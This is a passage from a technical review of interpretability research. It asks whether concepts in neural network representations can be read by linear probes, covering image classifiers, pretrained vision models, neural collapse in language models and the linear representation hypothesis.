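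A shortage of examples also probably doesn't explain the heartbeat results, since the linear probe has only 33 adjustable numbers. The network only had to tell normal beats from abnormal ones, and a single direction is enough for that. If fusion beats, which combine features of normal and ventricular beats, lie between the two along this direction, no single threshold would isolate them, but a curved probe could. The rarity of some categories complicates the comparison. Fusion beats make up only 0.7% of the original training set, so Crabbé and van der Schaar balanced the categories with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples between real ones. Many of the positive examples for a rare category were therefore probably artificial, while the test beats were real.

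The bird network's layer, by contrast, has five times as many dimensions as the probe has training examples. A hyperplane can therefore almost always fit the 400 training photographs, and Cover's theorem cannot explain why linear probes would do worse on new ones. A linear probe that fits the training photographs but makes mistakes on new ones may have found the wrong hyperplane among the many that fit.

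Too few training examples can lower a probe's accuracy even when the concept is perfectly separable. Suppose 100 of the 200 species share a concept. If we draw 200 positive photographs at random, we get two per species on average but miss about 13 species. Drawing 200 negatives misses about as many. Under complete neural collapse, every species is equally far from every other, so a probe does no better than chance on the species missing from its training set. Its overall accuracy would be about 93%, although a hyperplane separates the two groups without error. In real networks, similar species lie closer together, so a probe can do better than chance on the missing species.

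This limit would also affect curved probes, so it cannot explain why they did better, but differences in training might. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the linear probes by gradient descent with fixed settings and the curved ones with a standard support vector solver, so the probes differed in more than the shape of their boundaries. They also tuned the curved bird probes for each concept, which left the average at 93%. A support vector classifier with a linear kernel, tuned in the same way, would give a cleaner comparison.

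They repeated the bird experiment on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which is also 2,048 numbers wide. The linear probes did almost as well as the curved ones, averaging 87% against 89%, each with an uncertainty of one percentage point. The experiments therefore give good evidence of curved concepts in the digit and heartbeat networks, but only weak evidence in the bird networks.

### TCAR and TCAV measure different things

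Crabbé and van der Schaar also use the regions to relate concepts to classes. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's examples whose representations lie inside the concept's region. If the region for stripes contains the representations of 95 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score for zebras and stripes is 0.95.

The table shows how TCAR and TCAV scores at the penultimate layer correlate with the share of each class's images that have the concept, according to human labels. Each correlation is calculated across all pairs of a class and a concept.

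| Data | Pairs | TCAR and true share | TCAV and true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They interpret the lower correlations as errors in TCAV. For example, TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings and failed to associate the digit 2 with curvature.

However, TCAR estimates the true share by measuring the proportion of a class that a probe labels as positive, so any accurate probe will score well on this test. TCAV instead measures how sensitive the prediction is to the concept. For a network that recognises zebras only by their manes, the correct TCAR score for stripes is 1, but the comparison would count a sensitivity score that correctly showed no influence as a mistake.

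At the penultimate layer, a single CAV's score is always 0 or 1 if it is based on logits, so it cannot track a frequency at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar base it on probabilities, but with only two classes the result is the same, because the gradient of the first class's probability is

$$\nabla p(1 \mid x) = p(1 \mid x)\, p(2 \mid x)\, (w_1 - w_2)$$

The two probabilities are always positive, so the gradient points in the same direction for every input. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that in the heartbeat data, TCAR reflected how rare fusion beats are among abnormal beats and TCAV did not.

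The local CAV would be a fairer comparison for TCAV because it also measures sensitivity, but without assuming a flat boundary. The paper defines the local CAV but does not use it in this comparison.

To check whether the regions depend on a photograph's background, they also replaced the backgrounds of the bird test images with random scenes. The correlation for TCAR fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, random backgrounds reduced the performance of linear probes for everyday objects almost to chance. The curved boundary may not explain this difference, because the bird network had learned to recognise species, and the species alone determines these concept labels.

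A final test used the density to find which parts of an input indicate a concept. The maps for "loop" and "curvature", which often appear in the same strokes, were strongly correlated (0.71), while those for striped and solid backs were strongly negatively correlated. Correlations between the concept maps and maps of what drove the class prediction were weak, always below 0.25 in absolute value. This is some evidence that the regions respond to more than the predicted class, though such maps are hard to validate.

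### Cancer grades and film reviews

In one experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel and still read the concepts accurately. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict whether each would die of it. The inputs were age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, with which pathologists rate the two main patterns of cells in the tumour. The concepts were the five grades that doctors use to predict how likely the cancer is to spread. The network did not receive the grades, but the two Gleason scores determine them:

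| Grade | Gleason scores (primary + secondary) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Total of 6 or less |
| 2 | 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 |
| 4 | Total of 8 |
| 5 | Total of 9 or more |

The researchers fitted each probe to 250 patients with a given grade and 250 without it, using the 100 activations of the network's penultimate layer. Accuracy on new patients ranged from 90% to 100%. The scores also showed an association between higher grades and higher mortality. The researchers conclude that the network had implicitly discovered the grading system.

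The raw inputs offer a simpler explanation for most of this. The network has 21 inputs for five measurements, which suggests that each possible Gleason score has its own yes-or-no input. If so, a hyperplane in the input space can separate each of grades 1, 2, 3 and 5 from the other grades. For example, a probe can detect grade 2 by adding the inputs for "primary score 3" and "secondary score 4" and checking whether the total is 2.

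Grade 4 is more interesting because it has the geometry of the square. Patients with scores of 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 both have grade 4, while patients with 3 + 4 and 4 + 5 have grades 2 and 5. Each pair has primary scores of 3 and 4 and secondary scores of 4 and 5. If the patients are otherwise alike, the two pairs have the same midpoint, so no hyperplane in the inputs separates grade 4 from the rest. A perfect linear probe for grade 4 in the penultimate layer would therefore show that the network had rearranged the information. An accuracy of 90% would not be enough, because a probe can score that high by recognising 4 + 4 and ignoring rarer combinations. Running the same probes on the inputs, or on an untrained copy of the network, would show how much training contributed.

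The CAR method was also tested on a small text network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A probe for "contains a positive adjective" was right on 87% of 60 held-out sentences. The examples without a positive adjective came from a collection of poems, so the probe may have learned to recognise poetry instead.

### Three large pretrained models

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test of linear probes. It tests concept vectors on the 768-dimensional final representations of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, using up to 500 positive and 500 negative examples per concept.

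The linear probes were a support vector machine (SVM) and a logistic regression. For each, the researchers tried 20 strengths of regularisation, which limits the size of the weights, and chose the one that performed best on part of the training data. The curved probes were an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, for which they tried 105 combinations of settings, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify small tables of data.

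One set of concepts was 39 attributes of CelebA faces, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The other was four things that can appear besides the lesion in photographs from ISIC, a skin lesion collection: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers. The table shows the average AUROC on held-out images.

| Probe | CelebA, DINOv2 | CelebA, CLIP | CelebA, SigLIP | ISIC, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
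| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian SVM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TabPFN | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the tuned linear probes match the curved ones, with no statistically significant difference. The averages do match, but the claim about significance needs qualification. On CelebA, 3 of the 12 comparisons between a linear and a curved probe gave a p-value below 0.05, and the curved probes won slightly more often when compared concept by concept. On ISIC, the test could not have found a significant difference, because it compares results concept by concept, and with four concepts the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. Curved probes may therefore have an advantage, but one too small to change the averages at two decimal places.

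The choice between linear methods mattered much more. A difference-of-means probe, which also uses a hyperplane, scored about 0.05 lower than the tuned linear probes throughout. If it had been the only linear probe in the comparison, the concepts would have seemed curved. The number of examples mattered too. On CelebA, the difference-of-means probes stopped improving at about 300 examples per side, while the SVM and logistic regression were still improving and might have continued beyond 500.

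The methods had an average AUROC of about 0.9, and none separated all the concepts completely. Curvature is probably not the main source of the remaining errors, since very different curved probes did no better than linear ones. Some of the attributes, such as "attractive" and "big lips", are subjective, so inconsistent labels may explain some of the errors.

These results can be reconciled with those of He and colleagues, who found that small neural networks could still recover CelebA attributes after LEACE had removed the information available to linear probes. The representations may hold the same information in both linear and nonlinear forms. A curved probe would then add little while the linear form is present, but would become useful once LEACE removes it.

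#### Reading a concept and removing it

Two linear probes can also detect a concept with similar accuracy but point in very different directions. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each concept's vector and the most similar vector of any other concept. In DINOv2, it averaged 0.17 for the linear SVM and 0.82 for difference of means. CelebA's attributes overlap heavily (99.96% of the people with moustaches are labelled male), so the difference-of-means vector for moustaches includes much of the difference between men and women.

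They then removed each vector's direction from the representations and measured the effect on a classifier that predicts whether a face is male. On faces without the concept, removing the SVM's direction reduced accuracy by an average of 0.02 percentage points, while removing the difference-of-means direction reduced it by 15.3.

The difference of means did better in another test. Zaigrajew and colleagues watermarked photographs with misleading words, such as "husky" over a cat, which made classifiers based on SigLIP less accurate. They then tried to restore the accuracy by removing the watermark's direction. Using the SVM's direction left 39% of the lost accuracy unrecovered for cats, and 69% for goldfish with the word "church". Using the difference of means left only 11% and 19% unrecovered, although both methods detected the watermarks almost perfectly. This fits the theory behind LEACE,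 because removing the difference-of-means direction makes the average representations with and without the watermark equal, while removing the SVM's direction may leave much of the difference in place.

#### Models without classes

None of the three models was trained on class labels, so the results can't show how such training affects other concepts. CLIP and SigLIP may also have been trained on some of the concepts, because a caption can mention that someone is smiling or wearing glasses. DINOv2 is more informative because it was trained without labels or captions, and its AUROC of 0.88 on faces shows that many human concepts can still become linearly readable.

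### Concepts that are harder to read than classes

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, reported a much less favourable result for linear probes. They asked whether the concepts researchers use to explain a class are easier to learn than the class itself. If a network recognises a bedroom by first recognising a bed, "bed" should be easier to learn than "bedroom".

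They took representations from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a logistic regression for each concept. The concepts came from CUB and from Broden, which labels images with more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. They compared the results with how well existing classifiers recognise the 365 scene classes in Places365 and the 200 bird species in CUB.

They scored each probe by normalised average precision. Precision is the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct, and average precision summarises it over all possible thresholds. Precision is lower for rare concepts, so they adjusted every score as if the concept were as rare as a single class, 1 image in 365 for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds.

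| Data | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB concepts and CUB species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

A median of 2.3% is far below the 87% accuracy of linear probes on bird attributes in Crabbé and van der Schaar's ResNet-50. Much of the difference comes from the measure, because a probe can do well on a balanced test and still have very low precision for a rare concept. Suppose a probe is right about 87% of the birds that have an attribute and 87% of those that lack it. If only 1 bird in 200 has the attribute, the probe produces about 30 false positives for every true positive, a precision of 3.3%. The average over all thresholds will differ somewhat.

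The measure does not explain why the classes scored so much higher than the concepts, because the adjustment was the same for both. Part of the difference arises because the class scores came from networks trained to recognise those classes, while the concept probes used a network trained on ImageNet. A network that has never learned to tell 200 bird species apart may not group images of each species tightly, so the argument that tight classes make class-determined concepts separable does not apply to it. Probing the bird and scene classifiers themselves would have tested more directly what those networks represent.

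Ramaswamy and colleagues draw a conclusion about explanations rather than geometry. In one of their examples, the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door explained "bathroom", but all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network may recognise a bathroom from its overall look without identifying its contents. In that case, good separation of the classes is weak evidence that the network can identify a bathtub.

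#### Two vectors for the same concept

They also tested whether a concept has one stable direction. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, they fitted two CAVs for each of 32 common concepts, one using images from ADE20k and the other using images from Pascal (both part of Broden). The CAVs detected their concepts well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling", and the vectors for "rock" were almost perpendicular.

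Such a low cosine is strong evidence against treating either CAV as the concept's direction, but weaker evidence that the concept can't be read linearly. Suppose two numbers in a representation are always equal. A probe that reads only the first and one that reads only the second give identical outputs, yet their weight vectors are perpendicular. In a wide layer where many numbers carry overlapping information, probes trained on different pictures can weight those numbers differently. Applying each CAV to the other collection would show whether both still classify the same images correctly.

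The two collections also differ in what appears alongside each concept and in how often the concept appears. Dogs are in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences explain the disagreement. They found a similar effect with a method that names each neuron after the concept it responds to most. The method gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on which collection it used. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

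### Sex and age in gorilla recognition

In the bird tests, the same species appear in the probe's training and test photographs, so the probe may have memorised which species have an attribute instead of learning the attribute itself. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing probes on individual animals the network had never seen.

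They used DINOv3, fine-tuned to recognise individual western lowland gorillas from camera-trap images. The network has no softmax layer. It learned from a triplet-margin loss, which compares an image $a$ with another image $p$ of the same gorilla and an image $n$ of a different one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two representations. The loss is zero once the image of the other gorilla is farther away than the image of the same gorilla by at least the margin $m$. If we treat each individual as a class, sex is a class-determined concept, since all images of one gorilla share it. The loss contains no term for sex or age.

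The data consist of 45,232 images, with sex and age labels from primatologists. Linear probes for the two concepts reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 on new individuals. The sex labels covered only 46 gorillas in the training set and 21 in the test set. The result on new gorillas shows that the probe found something that males, or females, have in common, which a perfect fit to so few training gorillas would not show. Probes could still detect the concepts when trained on a single image of each individual.

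However, the original DINOv3, which had learned without labels, separated the concepts about as well, so the fine-tuning did not create this structure. The fine-tuning did change the directions that encoded the concepts, and by the last layer the directions for sex before and after it had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The study is therefore evidence that concepts can remain linearly separable after a model is trained to tell individuals apart, but not that such training makes them separable.

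Nolting and colleagues also tested whether the network responds to the direction for sex. They added it to an image's representation at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and looked up the five most similar images of other gorillas. In a significant fraction of cases, the majority sex among the five changed from that of the original gorilla to the opposite sex. They excluded cases in which the altered representation ended up unusually far from all real images, since a large enough push in any direction can produce a meaningless result. The changed matches are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy that the information affects the output.

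The direction may still include more than the animal's own features. In some photographs of a nursing mother, the regions that counted as evidence for "female" included the infant. Maturing males, who look more like females than fully grown silverbacks do, also had a disproportionate influence on the direction. Leaving any one gorilla out of the training data made little difference, so no single animal was responsible for the result. These probes were all linear, so the scores don't show whether a curved probe would have done better.

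### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the direct comparisons between linear and curved probes.

| Representations | Layer width | Examples per probe | Linear probe tuned | Result on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 | 400 | No | Curved clearly better |
| Heartbeats | 32 | 400 | No | Curved clearly better |
| Birds, Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 400 | No | Curved better, at 93% |
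| Birds, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 400 | No | Linear 87%, curved 89% |
| Faces, three pretrained models | 768 | Up to 1,000 | Yes | Same average AUROC |

Layer width is the most convincing explanation for the digits, because five dimensions are too few to make every grouping of ten classes linearly separable. For the heartbeats, the cause may be the training task. A network that only has to tell normal from abnormal doesn't need a separate direction for each kind of abnormal beat. The large pretrained models have wide layers and learned from varied images, with captions or without labels, so they had more dimensions for keeping many properties apart, and their training encouraged this more.

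The fixed settings of the linear probes are a more likely cause of the gap between linear and curved probes on birds than the number of photographs. The face experiments also had few examples for the number of dimensions, 1,000 for 768, so a hyperplane could have fitted almost any labels. The tuned linear probes still matched the curved ones. A shortage of examples lowers the accuracy of both kinds of probe, but it need not put linear probes at a disadvantage if the researcher chooses the hyperplane well.

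Even that doesn't explain why the gap was larger in Inception-v3 than in ResNet-50, since the photographs, concepts, layer width, number of examples and probe-fitting methods were the same. The two networks may arrange the species differently, or the fixed probe settings may suit the scale of one network's representations better than the other's. Tuning linear and curved probes for each network and testing them on species left out of the probes' training data could distinguish between these possibilities.

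The comparisons also omit the hardest case for the original question, which is concepts that vary within a class in a large classifier trained only on class labels. The face models had no classes, the bird concepts were determined by class, and the heartbeat network was small and had only two classes. Comparing tuned linear and curved probes for concepts such as "facing left" in a large classifier would test more directly whether ordinary training leaves within-class concepts in curved form.

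## Language models, where the classes are words

A language model is also a softmax classifier. Its input is text, and its classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. The two kinds of concept from the image case also apply here. "The next word is a day of the week" is class-determined, because each token either names a day or doesn't. "The writer is angry" is a within-class concept, because angry and calm texts can both continue with "the". But a language model has far more classes than dimensions, and its classes are not linearly separable.

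### More tokens than dimensions

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses among about 128,000 tokens using representations of 4,096 numbers. With about 31 tokens per dimension, the token means cannot be affinely independent, so the number of dimensions no longer guarantees that a hyperplane can separate every group of tokens from the rest. By Cover's count, even if each token's contexts shrank to a single point, hyperplanes could produce at most about $2^{26,000}$ of the $2^{128,000}$ ways to label the tokens "yes" or "no". A group of tokens chosen by coin tosses would almost certainly not be separable. Human concepts are less arbitrary, and training may put related tokens close together, so the tokens that belong to a concept may still be separable from the rest.

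ResNet-50 can store information in at least 1,049 dimensions that don't affect its class probabilities. A language model has more tokens than dimensions, so the differences between its token weight vectors almost certainly span all its dimensions. If they do, any change in the final representation alters some token's probability, and the model has no such dimensions in which to keep a within-class concept.

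*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears: few enough classes relative to the number of dimensions, equally common classes, unambiguous labels, and training that continues well after the network classifies every training example correctly. Language models violate all four. Ambiguity matters most for the original question. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, over half the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of these continue with a comma. A network computes the same representation whenever it is given the same text, so the examples that continue with a comma have the same representation as those that don't, and no boundary can separate them.

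Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and between 64 and 1,024 dimensions. Larger and longer-trained models were closer to collapse in some respects. Their class means were spread more evenly over a sphere, and their predictions matched the nearest class mean more often, but their weight vectors were not more closely aligned with the class means.

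The normalised spread within classes also fell dramatically, but the measure behind this result depends on the scale of the representations. For two tokens $c$ and $c'$, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert^{4}}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the spread of a token's examples around their mean $\mu_c$. The usual version has a power of 2 in the denominator. With a power of 4, doubling every representation cuts the measure to a quarter, although it has no effect on which examples a hyperplane can separate. Wu and Papyan also found that class means lie farther from their centre in wider and longer-trained models, so some of the fall may come from scale alone. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that the extra power had created a spurious hundredfold trend in an earlier version of that work.

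Abrahao instead divided the variance in 14 pretrained models into shares, which don't depend on scale. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance was between different contexts for the same next token, and 4–12% was between ten broad categories of token. In the other model, GPT-2 XL, the shares were 69% and 28%. The shares hardly changed when Abrahao raised the number of tokens from about 500 to 24,000–26,000, which is 12 to 34 times the models' widths.

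More training is unlikely to remove this variation, because accurate prediction requires some of it. Suppose the context shows that the next word is a day and helps to determine which one. If all such contexts had the same representation, the model would assign them the same probabilities. Abrahao proves for the binary case that the spread within a category must be at least proportional to the information that context gives about the choice of token. This variation leaves much more room for within-class concepts than a collapsed image classifier has, though a large share of variance doesn't show that any particular concept is linearly separable.

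### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who probe language models often appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which in its popular form holds that networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues found 447 papers from 2025 that use the term. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features do. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak one because it doesn't specify which features have linear directions.

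Their own version, introduced earlier with linear probes, concerns one concept at a time. In symbols, a network represents a concept label $y(x)$ linearly at layer $l$ if some weights $W$ and bias $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(W h^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\ell$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. Whether the network uses the representation is a separate claim.

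The choice of inputs can change the answer considerably. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", by adding and subtracting vectors, but fewer than 30% of a larger and more varied set. The choice of concept also matters. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map took countries to their capitals, but no linear map took companies to their chief executives. Such maps tended to exist for pairs that often appeared together in the training text.

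#### Why the middle layers are easier to read

Theories that use softmax and cross-entropy to explain why concepts are linear apply only to the final layer, where the model multiplies its representation by the token weight vectors. Yet Lee and colleagues find that probes and interventions usually work best in intermediate layers. In one broad study of properties such as truthfulness and flattery, probes and interventions worked best at layer 15 of 28. Most of the nonlinear representations in the survey came from final layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch between theory and evidence as an open problem.

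The theories cover only concepts that affect the next token, so they don't predict that the final layer is best for every concept. But researchers often probe for properties of the whole text. An angry letter and a calm one may both continue with "the". The intermediate layers must still keep information about the anger, because later words depend on it, but any trace of it at the final layer would alter the probabilities of the next token. This may partly explain the pattern. Similarly, in image classifiers, properties outside the training labels are often easier to read before the last layers.

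### Concepts behind the next token

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, extend to language the kind of theorem that recovers hidden factors from image labels. They assume that hidden concepts, each with a finite set of values, generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. If $c$ is one combination of concept values, such as "French, formal, about sport", the true probability of the next token is

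$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Their main result is that a model that predicts these probabilities perfectly has a final representation of approximately the form

$$h(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

The vector in brackets holds the log-probability of every combination of concept values, given the context. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all contexts.

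The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. For any combination $c$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

Liu and colleagues average both sides over $c$, weighting each combination by $p(c \mid y)$. They then subtract the equation for a reference token $y_0$ from the equation for each other token $y_j$. The left side is then the difference between two logits, $(w_j - w_0) \cdot h$. On the right, each $\log p(c \mid x)$ has the coefficient $p(c \mid y_j) - p(c \mid y_0)$. If the differences between weight vectors span all the dimensions, the equations have a unique solution for $h$. A large vocabulary helps meet this condition, since Llama 3.1 8B needs only 4,097 suitable tokens out of 128,000.

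The last term of Bayes' rule leaves a remainder that must nearly cancel between tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts. They also assume that the chosen tokens imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, and that adding any of these tokens to a context has nearly the same effect on those probabilities. These assumptions are demanding, because the differences $p(c \mid y_j) - p(c \mid y_0)$, which the proof needs to be small, are also the concepts' coefficients in the equation. Tokens such as "the" and "le", which are the most informative about whether a text is French, are the worst fit for the assumption of similar probabilities.

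#### Separating one yes-or-no concept

A corollary concerns two contexts that differ in a single concept. Suppose one context makes it 99% likely that the text is French and the other makes it 1% likely, with everything else equal. The log-probability of "French" then differs by $\ln(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6, and that of "not French" by $-4.6$. The representation therefore shifts by

$$h(x_1) - h(x_0) \approx 4.6\,(a_{\text{French}} - a_{\text{not French}})$$

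where the two vectors come from the matrix $A$. The direction is the same for every such pair, so a linear classifier can tell the two members of a pair apart.

The corollary applies only to concepts that are among the hidden variables. If the concepts are independent given the context, the log-probability of a combination is a sum with one term per concept, so $h$ is a sum with one vector per concept. A property that depends on whether two concepts agree, like stripes in the square of animals, may then have no separating hyperplane.

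Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data, with randomly generated concepts and networks that predicted a missing variable from the others. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when the networks received more variables, as the theory predicts. For real models, they used pairs that differ in one of 27 yes-or-no concepts, such as male and female. They computed a difference vector and trained a linear classifier for each concept, then took the scaled product of every difference vector with every classifier's weight vector. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, these products were close to 1 when both vectors came from the same concept and close to 0 when they came from different ones.

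This agrees with the corollary but is a weak test of it. A classifier trained on the same pairs will tend to point along their difference regardless of what the pairs have in common. Small products between different concepts are also unsurprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Lee and colleagues make the same objection to earlier claims that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. Accuracy on new pairs, compared with accuracy for arbitrary pairings of words, would be a better test of whether the concepts are linearly readable.

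### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the best-known counterexample to the strong hypothesis. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. A circle is not reducible because, however you rotate it, a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position.

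They searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped similar directions and examined the representations rebuilt from each group. Days of the week and months of the year lay in order around circles. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. They found few other interpretable examples.

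They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Days of the week | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

One experiment on Llama and Mistral moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's representation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but could not do the task, so a circle's presence does not show that a model can calculate with it.

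A circle refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction, but the days on it are still linearly separable. A straight line can cut off any one of seven points on a circle, or any run of neighbours such as Saturday and Sunday, but not a group like Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Of the 63 ways to divide seven days into two groups, a line in the plane can separate 21, and a linear classifier that also uses dimensions outside the plane may separate more. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space.

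#### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that interpretation, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

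Moving an early-layer representation around the circle at a constant speed changed the output little near each day and rapidly between days. The shifts for early and late times replicated, but explicit clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

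Gupta and colleagues also tested whether time of day is encoded as a position between days or along a separate direction. They used prompts that end just before the hour is given, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the difference between "late" and "early" outside the plane changed it by 1.1 hours in one direction and 1.8 in the other. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, as the linear hypothesis predicts.

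Representations of sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre as the two days became more equally likely.

These results favour separate clusters, which suit linear probes better than a continuous ring would. They don't contradict the evidence that the days lie on a two-dimensional circle or that models use it. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a distinct state, and that days are discrete. A continuous concept such as colour would be a harder test.

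### A text classifier with one hidden feature

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* is a clearer example of linear probes failing. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, trained a small network to detect eight properties of short texts and offered prizes for finding which one a hidden layer did not represent linearly. The properties are whether a text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and whether its sentiment is positive.

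A frozen language model turns each text into 384 numbers. Five more layers lead to eight separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each property, and each is more than 95% accurate. At the second of these layers, which outputs 64 numbers, linear probes for seven of the properties have an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, "country", a linear probe scores 0.49, no better than guessing, while a small neural network scores 0.99.

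The network stores "country" on the same axis as "food". A text has a positive position on this axis if it mentions a food and a negative position if it doesn't. Its position is close to zero if it mentions a country and far from zero if it doesn't. The four kinds of text might lie as follows, with round numbers for illustration.

| Text mentions | Position on the food axis | Position squared |
|---|---|---|
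| Food only | 3 | 9 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

A threshold at zero separates food from no food, but no threshold separates the two country rows from the others, because those two lie in the middle. Texts with and without a country also have the same average position, as striped and plain animals do in the square. A threshold on the squared position does separate them, and in the real network the squared position alone gives an AUROC of 0.98 for "country".

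Mentioning a country moves a text down the axis if the text also mentions a food and up the axis if it doesn't, so "country" has no consistent direction on that axis. This arrangement isn't due to a correlation in the data, since all four combinations of food and country were about equally common among 1,500 texts. It isn't due to a lack of space either, since the layer had 64 dimensions for eight properties.

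"Country" was one of the network's training labels. Each output applies a single hyperplane to the last hidden layer, so an accuracy above 95% means that "country" is almost linearly separable there. The later layers must have computed something like the square. Training on a label therefore makes it linearly separable in the last hidden layer, but not necessarily in earlier ones.

BlueDot presented the network as an exception to the usual pattern, so it is evidence that such an encoding is possible, but not that it is common. Engineers can also produce one on purpose by penalising any information about countries that a linear probe could read from a chosen pair of dimensions during training. In a variant of the network trained this way, the linear AUROC on those dimensions was 0.52 and the nonlinear AUROC was 0.97, while the network still predicted all eight properties with about 95% accuracy.

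### What driving models represent about a street

Models that take both images and text allow a direct test of concepts like "facing left". *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) probes six models small enough to run in a car. In each, a vision encoder processes patches of the image, and a language model receives the result together with a question.

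They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one concept. This prevents a probe from relying on backgrounds, as the probes for everyday objects in ResNet-50 did. For most concepts, they trained on 400 images per class at each distance from the camera and tested on 50 per class from a different simulated town. They rescaled accuracy so that 0% means guessing and 100% means no errors.

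| Concept | Example | What linear probes could read |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is there a pedestrian? | Almost perfect up to 20 metres, from the later part of the vision encoder onwards |
| Count | How many traffic barrels, from zero to four? | Good but imperfect, improving in the middle of the language model |
| Position | Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | Little in the averaged vision encoder, then about 90% in the language model at short distances |
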